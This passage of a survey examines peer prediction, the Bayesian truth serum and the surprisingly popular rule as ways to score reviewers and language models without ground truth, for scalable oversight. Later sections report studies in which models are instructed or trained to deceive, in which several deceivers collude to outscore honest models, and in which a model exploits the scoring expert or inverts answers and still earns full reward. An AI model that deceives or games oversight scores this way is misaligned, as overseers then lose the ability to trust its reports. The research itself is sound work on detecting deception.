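### Tests with people

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled experiment on whether people settle into the honest equilibrium. In it, 1,988 online workers played a game about Halloween. A group of children visits a house that gives out M&M's and gummy bears. Half of the houses give M&M's 20% of the time, and the other half 70%. Each child secretly receives one sweet and tells a clown which kind it was, and the clown pays the children according to their claims. Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds together. They could see a summary of each other's past claims but could not communicate.

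Gao and colleagues tried four peer prediction rules and a flat payment, which each worker received while playing alone.

| Payment rule | Pay if all are honest | Pay if all claim the same sweet | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 (M&M's) or $1.20 (gummy bears) | About 46% of groups all claimed M&M's; at most 5% were all honest |
| Both matches pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% all claimed gummy bears; under 4% were all honest |
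| Breaking unanimity pays | $0.90 | $0.80 | No group was all honest |
| Unanimity pays very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | No group was all honest |
| Flat payment | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two thirds of players were honest throughout |

When both matches paid the same, groups tended to settle on gummy bears, the more common sweet. Some players said afterwards they did this deliberately. The equivalent in a review panel where most work is sound would be to approve everything. Making unanimity unprofitable stopped players from coordinating but did not make them honest, and many seemed to choose almost at random.

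The results understate how many players were honest, because a group counted as honest only if every member was. Under the last two peer prediction rules, 16% to 20% of individual players told the truth throughout. Honesty also took no effort in this game, whereas a reviewer may need a day to find out what an honest report would be. Flat pay would probably do much worse for that kind of work, and Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may be better suited to tasks where honesty takes effort. They also warn that playing repeatedly with the same partners may have encouraged coordination.

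Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown list three other experiments that found honest reporting. In one, from 2012, Leslie John and colleagues asked psychologists whether they had engaged in questionable research practices. Those paid by the Bayesian truth serum, a related rule, admitted to more of them than a control group did. In another, from 2014, Faltings and colleagues saw no sign that uninformative reports were a problem. Shnayder and colleagues point out that participants in that study could choose from many answers, which makes it harder to coordinate. A review with only two answers, "approve" or "object", is closer to the Halloween game. Asking objectors to name the faulty line of code would give reviewers more possible answers and make blanket objections harder to match.

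There is some evidence that peer prediction can measure effort. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison in which peer prediction scores responded to changes in effort about as well as scores from checking a random 20% of tasks against ground truth. This held when workers were already making a reasonable effort. The paper's own analysis assumes that workers honestly report what they see, so it does not address whether a reviewer would suppress an unpopular finding.

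### Letting a later participant settle the bet

In a prediction market, people bet on an event, and the price serves as a forecast. The bets normally pay out when the event is decided. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that pays out without ever learning the answer. Participants arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The final forecast then takes the place of the truth. If the forecast was *p* before a participant arrived, she changed it to *q*, and the final forecast is *r*, she receives

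*r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

Suppose the market's forecast for the probability of a flaw is 10%, and a reviewer who has found one raises it to 60%. If the final forecast is 80%, she earns 1.27. If later participants ignore her and return the forecast to 10%, she loses 0.55. She breaks even if the final forecast is about 31%. Participants who all repeat the existing forecast earn nothing, because nobody has improved on it.

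This market can pay a participant who is alone in finding a flaw, because later participants see her forecast and can take it into account. If they believe her and know that the flaw is hard to spot, their own failure to find it should barely change their minds. If an honest participant is believed by the others, she expects the later forecast to equal her own on average, although it may be higher or lower.

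The design also has to prevent manipulation. Because two confident forecasts that agree pay more than two uncertain ones, a participant may gain by exaggerating and pulling later forecasts toward certainty. Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by ensuring that at least *k* people with independent information forecast after her. The last *k* participants cannot have such a reference, so they receive a flat fee. Suppose that each reviewer's private evidence points the right way with probability *a*, whether or not the work is flawed. The gap between a reviewer's own belief and the final forecast she expects is then at most

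¼ (*a*/(1 − *a*) − (1 − *a*)/*a*) × (2√(*a*(1 − *a*)))^*k*.

The market needs 45 later reviewers to guarantee a gap of no more than one percentage point if *a* is 0.7, and 11 if *a* is 0.9. Fewer may be enough in practice, since this is an upper bound, but a panel of ten is too small for the guarantee. The reviewers' evidence must also be independent given the truth. That condition is hard for AI reviewers to meet, since Kohli found that nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes.

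Srinivasan and colleagues did not test their self-resolving prediction market, and they call for experiments. Lehmann considers the name misleading, because participants trade only with an automated market maker and the scheme is really peer prediction in sequence. He is also sceptical about settling an ordinary prediction market by its own final price, which he compares to a bubble with no underlying value. Researchers once settled a market this way. It forecast whether scientific findings would replicate, and the replications were taking too long. The forecasts proved right in 75% of cases, but the traders had expected real results to settle their bets, so this accuracy is not evidence that a market works when traders know its final price will settle it.

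### Paying for reasons

A bare forecast gives later reviewers little basis for deciding whether a lone objector has found something or made a mistake. Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Why*, therefore designed a payment for explanations. Experts report in turn to a supervisor, each giving a probability and the reasons for it. Once the truth is known, an expert receives

*a* ln(supervisor's probability for the truth after the report / the same probability before it),

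where *a* now sets the size of the payments. Suppose *a* is 1 and an objection raises the supervisor's probability of a flaw from 10% to 70%. The objector earns 1.95 if the flaw is real and loses 1.10 if it isn't. If she is 90% sure, she expects to gain 1.64, and it makes no difference how many of her peers saw the same thing.

In their model, reasons are valuable because experts' information overlaps. Without reasons, nobody can tell how much of a new opinion rests on evidence others have already counted. If any two experts share 40% of their information, ten bare forecasts are worth about 2.2 independent ones, by the same formula Kohli applied to votes. With reasons, the ten are worth between 2.5 and 6.4 independent forecasts, depending on how quickly later experts run out of new evidence.

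Experts would normally have no incentive to write down their reasons, because a supervisor who trusts them would adopt their forecasts anyway. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore have the supervisor commit in advance to ignoring any report without reasons. The payments must then be large enough to make up for the effort of writing the reasons.

An expert has a weaker incentive to give her true reasons than to give her true probability. She earns the same for any explanation that leads the supervisor to the same forecast, so she could offer a convincing argument instead of her real one. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also paying her for the accuracy of the supervisor's later forecasts, because only her real reasons let the experts after her identify what is new in their own evidence.

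The paper proposes a version for cases where the truth never becomes known, and suggests that it could be useful for scalable oversight, possibly with a language model as the supervisor. Like the self-resolving market, this version closes at random, and it uses the supervisor's final probability in place of the truth. Later experts can earn money by correcting a misleading argument. The paper reports no experiments with either version. The objector in the example would again depend on being believed. If the supervisor's probability ended up back at 10%, she would lose 0.79 even though the flaw was real.

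## The Bayesian truth serum and the surprisingly popular answer

To use the peer truth serum, an overseer must already know how often reviewers object. In 2004 Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a scheme that gets this information from the respondents. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the whole group will answer.

### How the payment works

A respondent's payment is the sum of two scores. The information score rewards an answer for being more common than the group predicted. For an answer *k*, it is

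log(*x*ₖ / *y*ₖ),

where *x*ₖ is the share of respondents who gave that answer and *y*ₖ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it. The prediction score rewards accurate predictions. If a respondent predicted a share *p*ₖ for each answer, it is

Σ *x*ₖ log(*p*ₖ / *x*ₖ),

which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

Suppose 30% of reviewers object to a piece of work, and everyone predicted that 15% would. Each objector has an information score of log(0.30/0.15) = 0.69, and each approver has log(0.70/0.85) = −0.19. The objectors lose the vote by more than two to one but score higher than the approvers. The prediction score doesn't affect this comparison, because everyone made the same prediction.

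Like the peer truth serum, the scheme assumes that a reviewer who has found a flaw expects more objections than one who has found nothing. Since most of the group probably missed the flaw, she thinks the group's average prediction is too low and therefore expects objections to be surprisingly common.

If a peer learned that one more reviewer had made observation *k*, then by Bayes' rule she would multiply the probability she gives to the group's actual split of answers by *x*ₖ divided by her own prediction for *k*. The information score is the average logarithm of this factor over all peers. It in effect rewards a respondent for how much her answer would improve her peers' estimates of the split, so she does best by reporting what she really observed.

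For example, suppose 20% of submissions are flawed. Each reviewer notices a problem in 30% of flawed submissions and wrongly sees one in 5% of sound submissions. If everyone is honest and the group is large, a reviewer who sees a problem predicts that 20% will object, and one who sees nothing predicts about 9%. Their expected information scores are:

| What the reviewer saw | If she objects | If she approves |
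|---|---|---|
| A problem | 0.34 | −0.12 |
| Nothing wrong | −0.37 | 0.01 |

Both do better by being honest, although objectors will almost certainly be outvoted even when the flaw is real. The overseer doesn't need to know any of the percentages, but the reviewers must share them as starting beliefs. The reviewers' observations must also be independent of each other, given whether the work is flawed.

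*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026), which uses the truth serum as a reward for training a language model, notes that when the two scores have equal weight, everyone's payments add up to zero whatever they report. Reviewers therefore can't raise their total pay by agreeing to approve everything, although they would still avoid the work of reading. In the example, an honest reviewer who reads the work expects a total of 0, while one who approves without reading and predicts 10% objections expects −0.05. This difference gives her only a weak reason to look for flaws, and scaling up the payments would also multiply the losses of honest reviewers who were unlucky.

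### A minority smaller than expected

The truth serum rewards a minority for being larger than predicted, whether or not it is right. Suppose that only 1% of reviewers object, where the group predicted 2%. Each objector has an information score of log(0.01/0.02) = −0.69, and each approver has a score of 0.01. The objectors get this negative score even if they have found a catastrophic flaw, because the score depends only on the reports. Likewise, the 30% in the earlier example would still score 0.69 each if they all shared a misconception and the work was sound.

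A reviewer who finds a very subtle flaw can often predict this loss, and then she does better by approving, as she would under the peer truth serum. The proof that honesty is the best strategy doesn't cover her case because it assumes that each possible observation has its own answer. When her only choices are "object" and "approve", she can't report whether a flaw is subtle or obvious.

### Choosing an answer instead of paying for one

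*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same two reports to decide which answer to accept. Its "surprisingly popular" rule selects the answer that gets more votes than respondents predicted on average. The rule and the truth serum can be used separately. An overseer could pay reviewers a flat fee and still use the rule, or pay them by the truth serum and decide by majority vote.

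The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, probably because they know it is a large and historic city. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg. They also expect to be in the minority, while the people who say yes expect almost everyone to agree with them. The average prediction for the "yes" vote is therefore very high, and the actual vote is lower, so the correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular.

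Prelec and colleagues explain this with a model of two possible worlds. Suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it were not. People know these two figures but not which world they live in, so their predictions fall between 60% and 90%. If Philadelphia is not the capital, 60% of people say yes, which is a majority but is below the average prediction.

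Asking people how confident they are can't replace asking them for predictions. Prelec and colleagues show this with a second question, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). In their model, ideal respondents produce identical votes and confidence on the two questions, and only their predictions differ.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
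| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The rule is useful for rare flaws because it doesn't require half the panel to object. In the example with 20% flawed submissions, a panel of ten would on average predict about 11% objections when two of its members object. The actual share is higher than predicted, so two objections are enough to reject the work. If the reviewers' errors are independent, a flawed submission gets at least two objections 85% of the time and a sound one 9% of the time. A majority of six or more would object to a flawed submission only 5% of the time. An overseer who knew all the rates could set the threshold at two without the surprisingly popular rule. With the rule, an overseer who doesn't know them can find such a threshold from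 the reviewers' predictions.

It does so only if some respondents know the truth and foresee that most others will get it wrong. In the software example, suppose the eight approvers predict an objection rate of 5%. If the two objectors realise they are in a small minority and predict 20%, the average prediction is 8%, and the rule selects the objection. If they think the flaw is obvious and predict 80%, the average is 20%, which equals the actual share, and the rule selects neither answer.

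A mistaken minority can win in the same way. If eight reviewers approve sound work and expect no objections, while two misread the code and object but recognise that their view is unusual, the rule rejects the work. In theory, reviewers would allow for the normal rate of false objections in their predictions, but real reviewers may not know that rate.

Respondents can also manipulate the result. An objector who wants to win could predict that nobody will object, which lowers the average prediction and makes the objections look more surprising. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by paying respondents according to their truth serum scores, since a dishonest prediction lowers the prediction score. Respondents who find the prediction too difficult are less of a problem because they tend to guess an even split, which moves the result toward the majority's answer.

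### Tests on questions with known answers

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items. Three groups of about 30 to 50 people, mostly from MIT and Princeton, judged whether the largest city in each US state was its capital. Another 39 people, recruited online, answered 80 true-or-false trivia questions. Twenty-five dermatologists judged whether skin lesions in 80 photographs were malignant, and art professionals and MIT students estimated the prices of 90 artworks.

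Overall, the surprisingly popular answer was wrong 21.3% less often than the majority. It reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on trivia. On most of the trivia questions, respondents predicted a nearly even split, so the rule could rarely overturn a majority. The capitals were an unusually favourable test because the largest city is the capital in only 17 of the 50 states, so many people were likely to mistake the largest city for the capital while others knew the answer.

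The artworks are the closest parallel to reviewing work that is mostly sound. Expensive pieces are rare, so people who don't recognise an artwork reasonably guess a low price. When the true price was $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. They all relied on the same knowledge that expensive pieces are rare, and the majority vote counted that knowledge once for each person. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by lowering the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%. Reviewers who know that most submissions are sound may be biased toward approval in the same way.

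Data collected later for *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* also favour the rule on factual questions. The majority was wrong about 24 of the 50 state capitals, and the surprisingly popular answer was wrong about 7. On 500 school-level science statements, the majority made 114 mistakes and the surprisingly popular answer made 81. It made one more mistake than the majority on the 100 easiest science statements, so its gains there came from the harder ones.

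None of the 2017 studies used the truth serum to set respondents' pay. Participants received flat fees, donations or feedback, and some could earn bonuses for accuracy. The results are therefore evidence that an overseer can find a correct minority among people who have already stated their views, but not that truth serum payments would persuade a reluctant reviewer to object.

### Tests on forecasts

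The rule has been less successful at predicting events. Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, asked online workers to predict the winners of 256 American football games. They reported a small advantage for the rule among workers who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, but their corrigendum fixed a coding error and reversed the result. After the correction, the rule picked 170 winners, slightly fewer than a simple majority vote of the same workers.

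The rule can overturn a majority even when the minority answer is only slightly more popular than predicted. For one game, the workers expected 20% of the group to pick the Cleveland Browns over the Pittsburgh Steelers, and 22% did. The rule therefore selected the Browns, who lost. An overseer could require a larger gap between the actual and predicted votes, but would then miss some correct minorities.

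*Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three preregistered studies of predictions about football, the 2018 US midterm elections and basketball. The researchers also tested participants' knowledge to see whether the method works better with experts.

| Forecasters | Events | Majority correct | Surprisingly popular answer correct |
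|---|---|---|---|
| Students, football | 216 | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Students with the best football test scores | 216 | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| Online workers, elections | 110 | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Workers who called themselves extremely knowledgeable | 110 | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Workers with perfect scores on a politics test | 110 | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Mostly basketball fans, basketball | 465 | 65.9% | 67.3% |

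Groups with tested or likely expertise did slightly better with the rule than with a majority vote. The largest gain was 3.5 elections out of 110, and Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. People who merely considered themselves experts did worse with the rule. So an overseer should probably test reviewers' knowledge instead of asking them to rate it.

These weak results may apply less to code review than to forecasting. Nobody knows who will win next week's game, whereas a flaw in a program already exists and one reviewer may have seen it. In that respect, code review is more like the question about Philadelphia. But reviewers must also predict how their colleagues will vote, and the forecasting studies suggest that people with little expertise do this poorly.

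### Small groups

The truth serum's guarantee holds for a large crowd, but a review panel may have only three members. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014), a corrected version of a 2012 conference paper, shows that the original scheme can reward lying in small groups. The paper's example, adapted here to reviews, has three reviewers and a batch of work in which 70% of items are flawed. Each reviewer sees a problem in 80% of flawed items and 10% of sound ones. If the other two reviewers are honest, a reviewer who sees a problem has an expected score of −0.45 if she objects and 0.30 if she approves. In a very large group, she would do better by objecting.

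The scheme fails because of how it estimates frequencies in small groups. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, Prelec's formula adds one imaginary report for each possible answer. With three reviewers, the estimated share of objections cannot exceed two thirds, but a reviewer who has seen a problem predicts a share of 76%. The more common answer therefore tends to look less popular than predicted.

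In a panel of ten, the same adjustment can reward false objections. Suppose one reviewer objects although she has found nothing, while the other nine approve the work and predict 2% objections. The formula leaves out her report and that of one peer at a time, then adds the imaginary reports to the remaining eight, which gives an estimated share of objections of 10%. For each peer, she earns an information score of log(0.10/0.02) = 1.61.

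Witkowski and Parkes propose a robust version of the Bayesian truth serum that works with three or more people. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara review a program. To score Ana's verdict, the overseer starts with Ben's prediction of what share of reviewers will object. If Ana objects, the overseer raises this prediction, and if she approves, the overseer lowers it by the same amount. The amount is the largest that would keep both the raised and the lowered prediction between 0% and 100%. The overseer treats the result as a forecast of Cara's verdict and gives Ana a score of 1 minus the square of the forecast's error. Ana also receives a score of the same kind for her own prediction.

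If Ben predicts 10%, the forecast becomes 20% if Ana objects and 0% if she approves. Suppose Ana has found a flaw and thinks there is a 30% chance that Cara will object. The 20% forecast is closer to her belief, so she earns 0.08 more on average by objecting. If she thinks the chance is only 5%, the 0% forecast is closer and she earns 0.02 more on average by approving. Because the two forecasts are equally far from Ben's prediction, objecting earns Ana more on average whenever she thinks Cara is more likely to object than Ben predicted. The robust version thus solves the problem of group size but still penalises the only reviewer who can see a flaw.

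The robust version also loses the original scheme's protection against collective laziness. If all three reviewers approve without reading and predict no objections, each receives the maximum payment of 2. In Witkowski and Parkes's example, an honest reviewer who has seen a problem expects only about 1.6. But nobody has to pay money back, which should make the robust version easier to use with people.

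Witkowski and Parkes's design allows only two possible answers. Radanovic and Faltings (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*, extend it to more than two, which would let reviewers say how serious a flaw is. For the surprisingly popular rule, *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) develops a way to recover a full ranking when each person ranks only some of the options. Reviewers could use this to rank a long list of suspected flaws by importance. These extensions make the task more complicated for respondents, however, and Lehmann suggests that simple and intuitive schemes may be easier to test and apply.

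### Classifiers as the crowd

An ordinary machine-learning classifier, such as a spam filter, gives an answer but doesn't predict how other classifiers will answer. *Machine Truth Serum* (Luo and Liu, 2019) trains additional models to make this prediction. For each classifier and each possible label, a regression model learns from past items to predict what share of the other classifiers will agree. For a new item, the system averages these predictions and selects the label that is more popular than predicted. A second method skips the predictions and trains a single model to recognise when the majority is wrong, which requires items with known answers.

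Luo and Liu tested both methods with 15 classifiers on 12 data sets. They trained five kinds of classifier three times each, with 6%, 8% or 10% of the training labels deliberately flipped. On the 756 items where the classifiers disagreed most, the regression method got 121 more right than a majority vote did. The direct method got 131 more right among 522 such items, but 70 of these came from one data set of spam emails.

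The improvement over stronger methods was smaller. On three data sets, Luo and Liu compared the methods' overall accuracy with that of three standard ways of combining classifiers. The regression method was the most accurate on German credit data, at 77.2% against 75.6% for the best standard method. On breast cancer data, it scored 96.1% against 95.1%, but the direct method scored 94.0%.

The regression method also differs from the original idea in why predictions are wrong. A person's prediction can be wrong because she doesn't know which of two possible worlds she is in. The regression models receive the same item as the classifiers, so perfect models would predict every vote exactly and no answer would be surprisingly popular. The method therefore depends on its models' errors being informative, for instance when the classifiers vote differently on an item than they did on similar items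 in the past. Such a difference may be a useful warning that the majority is wrong, but it isn't evidence that any classifier could identify the right answer and predict the others' error.

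## Peer-based rewards tested on language models

Unlike an ordinary classifier, a language model can answer a question, explain its answer and predict what others will say, which are the reports that peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum need. In 2026, two research groups used such rules as training rewards and found that their models became more honest. A third group used the surprisingly popular rule to choose among the answers of models not trained with these rewards, and found that it did not reliably pick the true ones.

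### A small model as the expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score answers using three roles. The source is the model whose answer they want to score. The target is another model that answered the same question. The expert is a third model, possibly a much weaker one, which estimates how likely the target's answer is, first without seeing the source's answer and then after seeing it. The source's score is

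log *P*(target's answer | source's answer) − log *P*(target's answer).

All participants take turns as source and target, and each one's final score is its average as a source.

This is essentially Miller and colleagues' forecasting rule, except that the expert supplies the probabilities that the website had to know in advance. The second term does not depend on what the source says, so it can't change which answer scores highest. It gives a score of zero to an answer that doesn't change the expert's prediction. Suppose the expert thinks there is a 10% chance that the target will report a flaw, and raises this to 30% after reading the source's objection. The source scores log 3 = 1.10 if the target does report a flaw, and log(0.7/0.9) = −0.25 if it doesn't.

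In their slides for *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen illustrate the idea with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn? The correct answer is 4, because the trip around the large circle adds a turn to the obvious answer of 3, the ratio of the radii. Someone who knows this can guess that many people will say 3, while someone who says 3 has no reason to expect a 4. A well-informed source can therefore help an expert predict the answers of less informed targets, but not the other way round.

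The score gives a participant no reason to reveal information that it knows nobody else has, which limits its apparent promise for a reviewer who alone has seen a flaw. The slides acknowledge this weakness, which the older peer prediction rules share. They suggest using a group so large and varied that nobody can be sure of being the only one who knows, but describe this as closer to a heuristic than a robust solution.

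To test the score as a reward, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to undo the damage without using any correct answers. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which is about one sixtieth their size and had no special training for the role. For each question, Qiu and colleagues paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. They trained the damaged model on 120,000 such pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the better answer in a pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

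The training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking a model to grade the answers directly, even when the grader had 7 billion parameters. However, three of the four participants were honest, so the expert was mostly predicting honest answers. The training only had to bring back answers that Llama could already give before it learned to deceive.

### Why a weaker expert can detect deception better

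In a second set of experiments, Qiu and colleagues gave copies of the same model either honest or deceptive instructions and measured how well the scores separated the two groups. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion. The scores identified deception better as the size gap between participants and expert grew, and still worked well when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Models that graded answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

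Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can work out the case alone learns little from a witness, but one who can't must rely on the testimony, so honesty helps a lot and lying does a lot of damage. This widens the gap between the scores of honest and deceptive sources.

An honest answer can still be wrong, though, and the scores were much less successful at identifying correct answers. The table shows how strongly the scores correlated with correctness for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, along with the correlations for direct grading.

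| Size of expert or grader | Peer prediction score | Direct grade |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, so their signs are more informative than their sizes. With the two largest experts, wrong answers tended to score higher than correct ones. The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers, so an overseer still needs some ground truth.

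### Shared beliefs and collusion

The theory behind the score assumes that all participants and experts have the same starting beliefs. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays more. If beliefs differ, Qiu and colleagues prove that with probability 1 − *δ* nobody can gain more than *ε* by departing from honesty, provided that the number of participants and the number of experts are both at least

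(16(*I* + *L*)/*ε*) × log((*I* + *L*)/*ε* + *A*/*δ*).

Here *A* is the number of possible answers, *I* limits how strongly one answer can predict another, and *L* limits how much starting beliefs can differ. If both limits are 1, probabilities can differ by a factor of up to about 2.7. With two possible answers, keeping the gain from lying below 0.1 with 95% probability then takes about 1,300 participants and 1,300 experts. Smaller groups may be enough in practice, but the training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the evidence that the method works there has to come from the experiment's results rather than this theorem.

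The theorems also cover only one participant deceiving alone. When two or three of the four participants were deceptive and the expert had 7 billion parameters, the deceivers scored higher than the honest participants. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest participants still scored higher when there were two deceivers, but results were mixed when there were three.

With that smaller expert, Qiu and colleagues also compared each participant's score with the score it would have received by switching to deception while the others' answers stayed the same. On average, honesty scored higher, even for a single honest participant among three deceivers. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing a lone honest reviewer. But the four participants were copies of one model, so the honest one had no evidence that the others lacked.

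Most of the deceivers were following instructions to deceive, which may make them easier to catch than a model that has learned to mislead. Qiu and colleagues therefore also tested MisleadLM, which had learned to mislead through ordinary training on human ratings, and saw the same pattern. A harder test would train a model against the expert for long enough to find answers that exploit the expert. Training on a fixed set of pairs gives the model little opportunity to find them.

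A score of this kind can also treat dissent as a mistake. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer mathematics questions in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and took the last answer as the group's decision. Each earlier model received a score for how much its answer raised the probability it gave to that decision, and low scores led to larger training updates. Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Feng and colleagues describe the larger updates as pushing a model toward the group's decision, which would be harmful when the dissenter is right. But the loss they specify trains each model on its own answer, so it isn't clear that the updates have that effect.

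### The truth serum as a training reward

Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. They wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions, each with a user's opinion about the answer. During training, SmolLM3-3B produced 64 responses to each question. Every response contained an answer and a prediction of what percentage of people would say "true". The truth serum scored each response against all 64, including itself, and GRPO used the scores as rewards. The training never used the correct answers.

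Before training, the model gave a different answer on 23% of test questions when the user's opinion was present. After training, it did so on 4%. Its accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without it fell by 2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

In the earlier example, where 30% of the responses contradict the user and the group predicted 15%, each dissenting response earns 0.62 in total and every other response earns −0.27. GRPO therefore makes dissent more likely, whereas a majority-vote reward would make it less likely.

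Sampling all the responses from one model also satisfies the truth serum's requirement that respondents start with the same beliefs. Mytsyk and colleagues treat each response as a draw from the model's underlying belief, with some probability that it repeats the user's view instead. Under these assumptions, they prove that a sycophantic response earns less on average than an honest one in large enough groups. This average is over questions, so a sycophantic response can still earn more on a particular question. The result also does not guarantee that training will converge on honesty.

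If all 64 responses give the same answer and predict it with certainty, each one scores zero. GRPO learns from differences in score within the group, so it makes no update. The same would happen under majority voting, where each response in a unanimous group scores 1. So neither reward can teach a model in an oversight setting to raise an objection that never appears among its samples.

The truth serum doesn't push a model away from unanimity either, and it can even reward moving toward it. When answers have converged but predictions lag behind, the common answer is more frequent than predicted and earns a positive score. In two training runs, the model ended up giving the same answer whatever the user said. In one of them, accuracy near 50% showed that the model had simply settled on one answer.

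The rule also gives honesty and consistent inversion the same scores. Under consistent inversion, every response says "true" when the model believes "false" and vice versa, and the predictions are swapped to match. Reviewers could in principle receive the full reward by approving every flawed program and rejecting every sound one. Mytsyk and colleagues argue that a model is unlikely to reach this state, because it starts out mostly honest and any mixture of honesty and inversion scores lower than either alone.

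### Which part of the reward does the work

Mytsyk and colleagues repeated the training after removing parts of the reward or replacing it with other rewards. The table shows the results in percentage points for the same model and test questions.

| Reward | Change in answers that flip | Change in accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Full truth serum | −19 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
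| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| Correct answers | −18 | +17 |
| Peer truth serum | −15 | +14 |
| Robust truth serum | +11 | −13 |
| Robust truth serum with a fixed total payment | 0 | −5 |

Results were very poor without the prediction score, as the theory suggests. Without it, nothing rewards accurate predictions, so an answer can look surprisingly common only because the predictions are poor. Using the prediction score alone worked, which is harder to explain because that score does not depend on the answer. The prompt told the model it would be rewarded for answers that were more common than expected, and this instruction by itself may have discouraged agreement. Another possible reason is that responses with the group's majority answer may also tend to contain better predictions.

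The two robust versions have a stronger guarantee for small groups than the original, yet neither reduced sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the benefit comes from rewarding rare answers more, which both the original truth serum and the peer truth serum do. The robust versions reward a response for helping to forecast one peer's answer, so they don't penalise a group that drifts toward the user's view. But they are also much noisier, because each score depends on two other responses instead of the whole group. That noise alone could explain why they didn't reduce sycophancy. The result for the prediction score alone is another reason to be cautious about the conjecture.

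The experiments also lack a comparison with majority voting, which Mytsyk and colleagues leave for future work. The model was already right 80% of the time under pressure, so the honest answer was probably the most common one on many questions, and a reward for agreement might have reduced sycophancy too. Rewards that don't use predictions may also be able to favour a correct minority. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) treats a group of sampled answers as a graph, and its reward can favour a correct minority over a larger wrong group under certain conditions. Across 42 combinations of models and benchmarks, this reward improved accuracy by 21.7 points on average, compared with 20.4 for majority voting.

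The truth serum results come from a test set of only 100 questions, so an accuracy of 93% has a margin of error of about 5 points. Mytsyk and colleagues also trained each version only once. Three of the four other base models they tried showed no significant improvement on the true-or-false questions, although one of the three had little sycophancy to begin with. The fourth, Phi-3, improved, but the researchers chose its final version by hand after looking at its accuracy. Results were more consistent in longer conversations, where all five models held their positions longer on average, and the increase was significant for three of them.

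The method also takes about eighty times as much computation as training on synthetic examples with known answers, which reduced flips to 1%. The truth serum is therefore mainly of interest when nobody knows the answers, but its success is also hardest to check in those cases.

### Choosing among answers without training

Interest in surprising answers from language models began with a simpler idea. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, adapted the peer truth serum to a single model by scoring each candidate answer as

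*P*(answer | question) / *P*(answer | "?").

The denominator is the answer's background probability, which is its probability after a bare question mark. A model asked which Dutch city houses the government might give Amsterdam a higher probability than The Hague because the name Amsterdam is common. Dividing by the background probability corrects for this and gives The Hague the higher score.

Goel tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions. For LLaMA-2 7B, accuracy rose from 34% to 58%. Much of that gain may have had little to do with surprise, since adjusting the probabilities for the length of each answer raised accuracy to 54%. For GPT-2 XL, however, the length adjustment made no difference, and choosing the surprisingly likely answers still raised accuracy from 36% to 52%.

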